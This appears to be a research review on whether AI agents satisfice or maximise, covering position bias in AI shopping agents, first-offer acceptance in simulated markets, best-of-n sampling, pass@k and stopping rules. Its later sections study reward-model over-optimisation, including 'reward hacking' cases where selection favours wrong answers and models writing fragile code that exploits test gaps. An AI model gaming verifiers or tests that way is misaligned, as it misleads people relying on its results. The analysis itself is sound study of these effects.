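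For Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, however, the first slot was worth more than 80 per cent of the price. Llama picked the first product in about 97 per cent of trials. It could be stopping at the first acceptable product or habitually choosing the first slot, and making the first product clearly unacceptable would distinguish the two. Averaging over both orders would hide the behaviour, because a model that always takes the first product chooses each product half the time and appears indifferent.

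#### Separate pages and larger displays

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models compared two products on separate browser tabs. Order significantly affected the choices of four models with ordinary pairs, and of 13 when the products' ratings were matched. The number stayed at 13 when prices were matched too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order effect grew from 2 points to 47. We would expect this growth if models used order to break ties. Improving the second product to match the first would make no difference to a model that had already accepted the first and stopped looking.

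Twelve of those 13 models favoured the product they viewed second. This may be because the agent can add that product to the cart without going back to the other tab, so choosing it is a convenient way to break a tie. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which favoured the product it viewed first by about 90 points even when ratings and prices differed. It was the only model in the study that behaved like an extreme satisficer, though a habit of choosing whichever product came first would produce the same result. People who saw the ordinary pairs favoured one position by only 4 points, which was not significant.

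In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight products, placed at random in two rows of four. The table below gives the choices their estimates imply if all eight products were identical. Its last row gives the prediction for a satisficer that reads the products row by row, assuming that the products vary and a fifth of them are acceptable.

| Chooser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
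|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |
| Satisficer, p = 0.2 | 22% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but none shows the steady decline of a satisficer. GPT-4.1's share drops after the first position and then stays level for the rest of the row. The peaks for Claude and Gemini come later in the row. (The estimates assume that each column has the same effect in both rows, which smooths the pattern somewhat.)

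Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce these effects. The effects also persisted when the products were shown as a plain text list with no images, although Claude then favoured the top of the list. The layout therefore influences the effects, but the models' vision is not their main cause.

Simple tie-breaking can't explain position effects as large as those Allouah and colleagues found. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini it offset a price increase of about 17 per cent. These products differed in brand, rating and reviews as well as price, so price may have mattered less than in Buecheler and colleagues' identical pairs. The effects would be consistent with a large bonus for a product's position or with uneven attention to the options.

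In another of their experiments, which comes close to planting a better option at random, one of eight otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper or better rated. A satisficer that found all eight acceptable would miss the best one 87.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9 per cent of the time and an extra 0.1 stars about 15 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1 per cent discount more than 63 per cent of the time. Misses became rarer as the advantage grew, whereas a satisficer with a low threshold would miss large advantages as often as small ones. GPT-4.1 was evidently comparing the listings, with some errors.

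### Offers that arrive one at a time

When offers arrive in sequence, a chooser can stop early in the ordinary sense, by accepting one before seeing the rest. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

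The customer's utility is the value of the order minus its price, and an order missing even one required item or amenity has no value. The experimenters set the value of a complete order at twice its average price, so the customer gains as much when the assistant buys the right meal at the average price as they lose when it buys the wrong one at that price.

One experiment tested for position effects in search results by listing three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position almost equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third business listed 57.1 per cent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 per cent for contractors.

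The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 per cent in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although this GPT-4.1 result shows an advantage of only 4.5 times.

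These two findings are compatible. If an assistant writes to all three businesses and accepts whichever answers first, its choices will be spread evenly over the search results as long as response times don't depend on list position. The even spread therefore doesn't prove that the model compared the listings.

#### Were the assistants satisficing?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants were satisficing by taking the first acceptable offer. The 100 per cent results fit this well, as does the contrast with the search results, since the lean appeared only where the assistant could act before it had seen everything.

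However, they describe no trial in which a better proposal arrived late, which would distinguish early stopping from tie-breaking. If the proposals were identical, like the businesses in the list test, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. An assistant that waited for all three and then broke the tie in favour of the first would leave the same record of payments. The assistants also collect their messages in batches, so they may have had several proposals when they chose. The experimenter therefore has to log which proposals had arrived before the payment.

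A strict threshold also does not easily explain GPT-4.1's 60 per cent, because a satisficer should take the first of three identical, acceptable proposals every time. Suppose that the 26.7 per cent of choices not accounted for went to the second proposal. The shares would then be 60, 27 and 13 per cent, almost exactly what the position formula gives for three options with p = 0.57. But the formula assumes that each proposal has its own independent chance of being acceptable, so the model would have to judge identical proposals differently. The match may also be luck, because two purchases in fifteen would give 13.3 per cent, and the sample may have been that small.

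Another part of the study is evidence against the simplest version of satisficing, in which an assistant takes the first suitable proposal whatever its price. When the market supplied each assistant with the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did better than a baseline that chose at random among the businesses that met every requirement. Unless cheaper businesses tend to answer sooner, an assistant that took the first suitable proposal should only match that baseline, so these two models must have taken some account of price. They may have compared prices in messages before any proposal arrived, or held out for a price below the average, which their instructions stated. Holding out for a lower price would still be satisficing, with a stricter threshold.

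#### More search results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues also increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, in a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Total customer utility, which they call welfare, fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, reports in a summary that welfare for Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600 units. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but across the models, contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

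The small number of contacts fits early stopping, but early stopping alone does not explain the fall in welfare. The simulation generated only about three businesses around each customer's order, so most of the extra results were irrelevant. A satisficer that checked every requirement would reject the irrelevant results, and its welfare should level off. For welfare to fall by two-thirds, assistants must have bought incomplete orders, paid too much or failed to buy at all.

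Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead assistants to talk to unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals arrive early and are accepted. This explanation holds only if assistants accept proposals that do not meet the request, either because their threshold for accepting is well below the one in their instructions or because they misjudge what the proposals contain. Sorting the purchases by completeness, price and order of arrival would show which of these happened.

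#### Follow-up work in 2026

The closest follow-up studies do not repeat the first-proposal test on newer models. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for taking whichever option comes first, because choices made that way do not show what the model values.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives transcripts of a model selling an item to three buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained model pursued Buyer 1, whose $10.50 bid was the highest and who could pay up to $25.40. It never approached Buyer 3, who could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the model probed all three buyers. The untrained model stopped exploring too soon, but it may have been following the highest bid, a weak signal of value, instead of accepting the first adequate offer.

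A direct test would release the proposals one at a time. The first would meet every requirement at $10, and a later one would offer the same order for $9, $7 or $5. In half the trials, the experimenter would tell the assistant that two more proposals are coming and that waiting carries no penalty. A satisficer with a price limit above $10 should pay $10 in every case. A maximiser that believes the message should wait for the cheaper offer, even if it breaks ties in favour of the first proposal. In the trials without the message, a maximiser might also accept the first proposal because it does not expect another.

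## Drawing more samples: what a best-of-n curve measures

A shopper chooses from existing listings, but a language model that solves a maths problem or writes code has to generate the options itself. An experimenter can therefore add options by asking for more answers. In best-of-n sampling, a program collects n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Results often keep improving as n grows, but the program is doing the maximising, whatever rule the model follows.

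### Producing a good answer and picking it

In best-of-n, the program sends the model the same prompt n times. It sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, above zero so that the answers differ. The model generates each answer independently, and the verifier then selects one.

Best-of-n works only if at least one of the n answers is good and the verifier picks it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. They also selected answers by majority vote and with a reward model, but even with the method that gained most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50 to 41.41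 per cent. An experimenter who saw only the selected answers would report a plateau, although the model was still solving new problems.

Coding results show the same gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 100 programs per problem from a model that solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt. Choosing a program that passed the unit tests raised this to 77.5 per cent, while choosing the program with the highest average log-probability raised it only to 44.5 per cent. Both methods chose from the same samples, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from the selection.

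### pass@k

When answers are simply right or wrong, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is called pass@k. If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has p = 0.01, so pass@100 is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent.

In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a pool of N samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

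pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from N. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct sample. With 2 correct samples in a pool of 200, a random group of 100 misses both about a quarter of the time, so the estimate is 75 per cent.

Substituting c/N for p in the first formula is simpler but gives a biased estimate. When p is 0.01, this estimate of pass@100 averages 55 per cent across pools of 200 samples, while Chen and colleagues' formula averages the correct 63 per cent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that that formula requires independent samples and a pool that is reasonably large relative to k. If k equals N, the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1.

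A benchmark's pass@k is an average over many problems, which can have very different curves. Suppose one model has a one in ten chance of solving each problem on each try, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10 per cent. With 20 samples, the first model reaches 88 per cent and the second stays at 10. We can't tell from the second model's flat curve whether it would settle for an adequate answer.

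When answers are either right or wrong, pass@k cannot distinguish a program that stops at the first correct answer from one that always draws all k samples. Both succeed equally often, because further samples cannot improve on a correct answer. When p is 0.01 and the limit is 100, the program that stops early draws 63 samples on average. To tell the programs apart, an experimenter needs to know how many samples each drew or use a task with graded scores.

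### Why the curve does not identify the model's rule

Even with graded scores, a best-of-n curve can rise for a satisficing model and stay flat for a maximising one. Suppose a model has forty ideas for answering a question, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it satisfices with a threshold of 0.8 and considers its ideas in a new random order each time, a single answer is worth 0.9 on average. Different samples give different acceptable ideas, so best-of-n rises towards the value of the best idea, which averages 0.976. If the model instead compares all forty ideas without error and writes up the best, it gives the same answer every time, so its curve is flat at 0.976.

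A rising curve shows that the samples vary, that the verifier can rank them at least roughly, and that a single answer often falls short of the best the model can produce. It does not show whether the model settled for an adequate idea or misjudged which of its ideas was best.

The experimenter can also make the curve steeper by raising the sampling temperature, without changing the model's threshold for a good enough answer. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures make the samples more varied.

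A flat curve can also result from causes other than satisficing, such as identical samples, a verifier that cannot rank them, or a task that is far too easy or too hard. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, a family of older open models, solved none of the competitive programming problems tested, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Their curve was flat because they could not write a correct answer, so it is not evidence of satisficing.

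### Programs that decide when to stop sampling

Drawing a fixed number of samples is like deciding in advance how many sellers to visit, as Stigler's buyer does. Since 2025, researchers have applied later search theory to sampling, using programs that check after each answer whether another is worth the compute.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, treat each sample as a draw from a normal distribution of reward scores with unknown mean and variance. Their program first draws three answers to get an initial estimate of both. It then repeats the following steps:

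1. Measure how far the best score so far lies above the estimated mean, in standard deviations.
2. Look up the expected gain from continuing, which also depends on how many samples remain.
3. Stop if the expected gain is no greater than the cost of a sample. Otherwise draw another answer and update the estimates.

The program returns the best answer it has seen. On competition mathematics, with a limit of 32 samples and one of the two reward models tested, it did nearly as well as best-of-32:

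| Model | One answer | Best of 32 | BEACON | BEACON's average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The program can stop early because one score is far above the others, or because all the scores are nearly the same. In the second case it stops even if every answer is poor, since another sample would probably be no better. A short search therefore doesn't prove that the chooser found something satisfactory.

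In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) adapt Weitzman's rule to an unknown distribution of rewards. Their program estimates the distribution's upper tail from the better half of the scores so far and uses it to estimate the reservation value. It deliberately sets this estimate high to guard against stopping too soon on limited evidence, and stops when its best answer's score reaches the estimate.

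Users who cannot put a price on a sample can use a "good enough" version instead. They set a target between 0 and 1, where 1 means an answer as good as the estimated 99th percentile for that prompt. For targets of about 0.75 and above, this version needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer samples than a fixed best-of-n of the same average quality, across four language models and two reward models. BEACON's savings of 51 to 84 per cent in the table are not directly comparable, because they are measured against a fixed 32 samples and come with a small loss of accuracy.

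The "good enough" version looks like a satisficer, but its threshold changes with the prompt. If every reward rose by the same amount, the 99th percentile would rise equally and the program would draw about as many samples as before. It would therefore look like an optimiser in the earlier test of shifting all the values.

Other programs stop sampling when the answers agree, which requires no reward model. Wan and colleagues tested one as a baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 49.3 per cent using 4.6 samples on average, while a majority vote over 16 samples scored 50.0 per cent. When the samples agree, drawing more would probably not change the answer, but they may all share the same mistake.

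In all these methods, the program controls when sampling stops. They are useful for testing a model because they show when a chooser would have stopped, given the same drafts, if it weighed the gain from another draft against the compute or time needed to produce it.

### Letting the model decide

A more informative test lets the model decide how many drafts to write and when to submit one. The experimenter tells the model the cost of each draft and shows it each draft's score. When the model submits, the experimenter saves its context and has the model write, say, twenty more drafts, each starting from that saved context. The average gain from these drafts estimates the expected gain from one more draft, which is the expected gain in the reservation-value equation with r set to the best score so far.

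*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same quantity to decide when to end an agent's attempt at a task. A small separate program predicts the gain from the agent's actions so far. The method generally saved more tokens at the same quality when r was the best result from all attempts instead of the current attempt alone, because improving the current attempt doesn't help unless it beats the best earlier one.

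Suppose a model has a draft worth 0.8, and each new draft subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. If new drafts are worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the expected gain from one more is 0.02 before the deduction, so a maximiser should submit. If the range is 0 to 2, the expected gain is 0.36, so it should continue. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 submits in both cases. The model needs the range of values, either from the instructions or from earlier scores. If later drafts build on earlier ones, the experimenter should also measure the gain from several more drafts, since the first revision alone may not improve the work.

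#### Models that control their own sampling

The closest existing experiment is in *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026). A coordinating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can request up to eight independent solutions to a problem. After each one, it either requests another or writes the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it requested 2.14 solutions on average and scored 85.86 per cent, compared with 83.33 per cent for a single answer.

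Stopping after about two of eight may not reflect satisficing, because the prompt said that one solution was not enough evidence and that each further request had to justify its cost. Two is about the fewest requests these instructions allow. There may also have been little left to gain, since majority voting on the same questions did no better than a single answer. In a version that could also choose among several solver models, Qin and colleagues changed the instructions to demand stronger evidence before stopping. Moving from the medium to the highest setting multiplied the cost by 1.5 to 1.8 on three of four benchmarks. The stopping point therefore depends partly on the prompt, so an experimenter studying the model's own threshold should leave such guidance out.

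Qin and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, a loop in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, with and without early stopping.

| Benchmark | Could stop early | Could not stop early |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (very hard exam questions) | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | 21.4% | 21.1% |

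On three of the four benchmarks, the model seems to have missed some gain by stopping early, but the evidence is weak. Every HLE-Verified score is a whole percentage, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions, so the largest difference may be only five questions. The model may also have stopped because it wrongly believed its answer was correct, and a maximiser with the same belief would have stopped too.

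#### Separating the judgement from the decision

A model may judge its results accurately and still not act on the judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept querying a source after judging its results useless. Even when the experimenters wrote each judgement and a running count of the useless results into the agent's context at every step, the agents did not stop on the basis of the count, so their stopping points would be little evidence of any threshold.

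One remedy is to let a program act on the model's judgement. In *SVR* (2026), the model judges its own answer and states its confidence, and a fixed rule uses both to decide whether it gets another turn. In *BAGEN* (2026), a program ends a run as soon as the model predicts that the run cannot succeed. This saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Both arrangements may use computation well, but the rule that turns the model's judgement into a decision to stop is part of the program.

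*HESP* (2026), a study of agents that investigate security alerts, separately varied who chose the next check and who could end the search. For one model that chose its own checks, the share of cases completed correctly rose from zero to 86 per cent when a controller could also end the search. For another, it fell from 90 to 82 per cent. The same design would work for sampling drafts. If results change when the only difference is who can stop the sampling, the stopping rule is responsible.

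#### Independent attempts as a benchmark

Brown and colleagues kept all attempts separate and expected that feedback, or access to earlier attempts, might improve the results. However, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent samples combined by majority vote beat samples that built on earlier ones for all three models compared on a 2025 mathematics competition.

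Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared repeated independent attempts at 216 programming problems with an agent that could run and debug its code. Independent attempts solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of model calls. Dong and Shigida show that with a large enough budget, the best method to repeat is the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is its chance of success and c its cost. For example, an attempt that costs $0.10 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 1.05, while an agent run that costs $1 and succeeds half the time scores 0.69. With $2, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent for twenty such attempts and 75 per cent for two agent runs.

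A model that controls its own search may therefore fall below the pass@k curve without settling for a good-enough answer. Some of Dong and Shigida's agents kept making small changes to the same wrong strategy. The experimenter should estimate the remaining gain by continuing from the model's own context, because fresh independent samples might show a large gain that the model could not have obtained by carrying on with its current approach.

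## Plateaus caused by an imperfect verifier

If the verifier that chooses from a model's samples makes mistakes, results can level off even though the model keeps producing better answers and the program keeps searching for them.

### Verifiers that only pass or fail an answer

Suppose a program redraws answers until one passes a set of tests. Each answer is correct with probability p. The tests pass a share TPR of correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of wrong ones (the false positive rate). A draw is therefore correct and passes with probability p·TPR, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The program returns the first answer that passes, so the chance that this answer is correct is

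accuracy = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. If p = 0.1, TPR = 1 and FPR = 0.05, accuracy is 0.1/0.145, or 69 per cent, for any number of draws. More draws make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not change how often a passing answer is correct.

If the program has a limit on draws and fails when nothing passes, its accuracy climbs towards 69 per cent and stays there:

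| Most draws allowed | Accuracy with these tests | Accuracy with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% |
| 20 | 66% | 88% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |

As with pass@k, the curve does not show whether the program stops at the first answer that passes or always draws the full number of answers and picks the one with the highest score. In the second case, all the passing answers tie for the highest score, and one picked at random is correct 69 per cent of the time.

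The length of the search can also mislead an observer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of draws is 1 divided by the denominator of the formula. In this example, the average is 6.9. If the tests passed 20 per cent of wrong answers instead of 5, the program would stop after 3.6 draws on average and be right only 36 per cent of the time. An observer might attribute the shorter search and worse results to a lower threshold, although only the tests had changed.

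Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and measured it on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the hidden tests rose almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy fell. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they sampled, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than those models' passing programs.

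Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that exploits gaps in the tests. At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, based on the formula. A weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong even if the tests catch the same share of errors. In the example, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 69 to 17 per cent.

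An experimenter should calculate the limit for each problem separately and then average the limits. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.01, and the same tests as before. The limits are 95 and 17 per cent, so the benchmark's plateau is 56 per cent. Putting the average p of 0.255 into the formula would give 87 per cent, and the lower observed plateau would seem to need another explanation, such as early stopping.

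Mixing easy and hard problems can also make a curve bend downwards. In a further analysis, Stroebl and colleagues gave a program 1 point for a correct answer, nothing if no answer passed, and a penalty for a wrong answer that passed. Even without a penalty for computation, the best limit on draws was often below 10. With a single problem, every passing answer is equally likely to be correct, so the best limit would be either zero or infinity. In a mixed set, the easy problems get a passing answer within a few draws, which leaves mostly hard problems, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong.

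### Graded scores with errors

A reward model gives each answer a graded score. In the simplest case, the score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the expected highest of n scores is √2 times that of n standard normal draws. True value accounts for half the variance in scores, so an answer's expected true value is half its score. On average, the selected answer's true value is therefore √2/2, or about 0.71, times what errorless selection would give.

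| n | Selected answer's score | Its true value | True value with errorless selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. Normally distributed errors with constant variance therefore slow the gains but do not cause a plateau.

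Whether true quality keeps rising depends on how quickly the verifier's errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A correct answer then scores s if the verifier's error is s − 1, and a wrong answer scores s if the error is s.

With normal errors, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one as s grows, so the highest scores almost always belong to correct answers. The density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor with every unit, so the smaller error is e<sup>1/b</sup> times as likely as the larger however high the score, where b is the scale of the errors. With b = 1/3 this ratio is about 20, the same as TPR/FPR in the earlier example, and with p = 0.1 accuracy again levels off at 69 per cent. If the errors have a heavier tail than Laplace errors, as with Student's t distribution, the ratio returns to 1 at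 extreme scores. The highest score then does not indicate whether an answer is correct, and accuracy eventually falls back to 10 per cent, the same as for an answer picked at random.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these three outcomes hold for any true values within fixed bounds, if the errors are independent of those values. The paper also simulates selection from up to 512 answers with uniformly distributed true values. Quality never fell with normal or Laplace errors. With t-distributed errors, it rose and then fell at 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails). At 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 answers, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

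Even normal errors can make quality fall if they are larger for worse answers, because the highest scores then tend to come from bad answers with large errors. In one of these simulations, quality dropped by 1.94 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and ended below what random selection would give.

### Fitted curves for over-optimisation

Before this theory existed, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection on an imperfect score intensifies. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored them with the gold one.

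For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the gain in gold score over a single random answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. Its square root is d. The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d increases. Both depend on the reward model used for selection. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

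The distance d grows slowly, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 2.43 at n = 1,000 and 3.16 at n = 60,000, so a peak in this curve can look like a plateau. If quality peaked at n = 1,000, then under the formula the gain at n = 100 would be 95 per cent of its peak, and the gain at n = 60,000 would be 91 per cent. An experimenter with noisy measurements could easily see a flat line across this range, even though the selecting model's score would still be rising.

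Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal errors cannot produce a decline. The errors in their reward models must therefore have had heavier tails or depended on the answers.

They found that more training data improved the results but could not fit a simple rule to the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their rule, the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of ln M and KL, where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Once KL passes about ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and quality levels off or falls. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, raises the maximum gain from selection by only about 40 per cent.

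Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and selecting models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold score. In both studies, though, the "true" quality is a score from another reward model, and people might judge the selected answers differently.

### When drawing more answers can do harm

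A reward model can be accurate on a model's usual answers and badly wrong on rare ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what this implies for best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε², its average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. A wrong answer that turns up once in n draws has little weight in this average, so the reward model can overrate it by as much as √n·ε without raising the average above ε². Best-of-n will probably draw and select such an answer.

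The other quantity in their analysis is coverage, which describes how readily the model produces the answers we want. To measure it, they divide each answer's probability under an ideal chooser by its probability under the model, and average these ratios over the ideal chooser's answers. The average is called C, and a high C means poor coverage. If the ideal chooser gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the model does, C is 1/p, so a model that is right a tenth of the time has C = 10.

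Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of the ideal chooser by at most

C/n + √n·ε

More draws shrink the first term but enlarge the second. The first shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among the draws. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)<sup>2/3</sup>. If the reward model's typical error fell to an eighth, the best n would be about four times as large and the upper bound on the shortfall about a quarter as large. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times √C·ε, and the same improvement would cut that limit to an eighth.

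These worst-case results show that some combinations of model and reward model make best-of-n deteriorate, but not how common those combinations are. Best-of-n also does better when none of the ideal chooser's answers is much rarer under the model than C implies. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition if we use the ideal chooser described above. The first term then falls exponentially with n, and a well-chosen n gives a guarantee close to the best possible.

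Huang and colleagues also observed the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they used a reward model called OASST for best-of-n selection, accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew, while the selected answers' scores kept rising.

They designed an alternative that avoids the decline. It sets a cut-off from a first batch of scores, then goes through a second batch and accepts each answer with a probability that rises from zero at the cut-off to one at the highest possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts. From outside, this program looks like a satisficer with a slightly random threshold. But it is designed to get the highest true quality from a verifier whose top scores are unreliable, so even a maximiser may have good reason to stop at a threshold when its verifier makes errors.

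### Competition between right and wrong answers

Yano and colleagues explain the different curves by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. With two draws, the verifier affects accuracy only if one answer is right and the other wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from n = 1 to n = 2 if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With very many draws, the top-scoring answer comes from whichever group, right or wrong, has the heavier upper tail of scores.

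If both groups have normally distributed scores, their means determine how the curve starts and their spreads determine how it ends, which gives four kinds of curve. The percentages are the shares of cases whose measured means and spreads fitted each description.

| | Right answers' scores more spread out | Wrong answers' scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | rises throughout (18%) | rises, then falls (71%) |
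| Wrong answers have the higher mean | falls, then rises (1%) | falls throughout (10%) |

When accuracy first rises and then falls, the wrong answers' highest score catches up with the right answers' at roughly

n* = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)]

where μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and μ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub> those of the wrong answers'. This number is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 2 and the right answers have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 3,000 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 and only about 7 when it is 2. (The approximation is rough for such small numbers.)

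Yano and colleagues tested this account on the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues collected for mathematics and programming. They used six reward models to score the answers, which covered 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. The next table gives accuracy for four of the reward models, on all the problems and on those that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, their term for a rise followed by a fall.

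| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising slowly at 8,192 answers while accuracy on the hacking cases collapsed. With a different mix of problems, the gains and losses could have cancelled out, leaving the average flat. The figures for 8,192 answers are less certain than they look, because each draw came from a pool of only 10,000. More than half of the draws would have included the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends heavily on a few answers.

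The 71 per cent in the earlier table probably overstates how often accuracy will fall, because the standard deviation reflects the whole range of scores, while best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring answer. For Llama-3-8B's answers to GSM8K, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Much of the wrong answers' extra spread was therefore among low scores, where it cannot affect selection.

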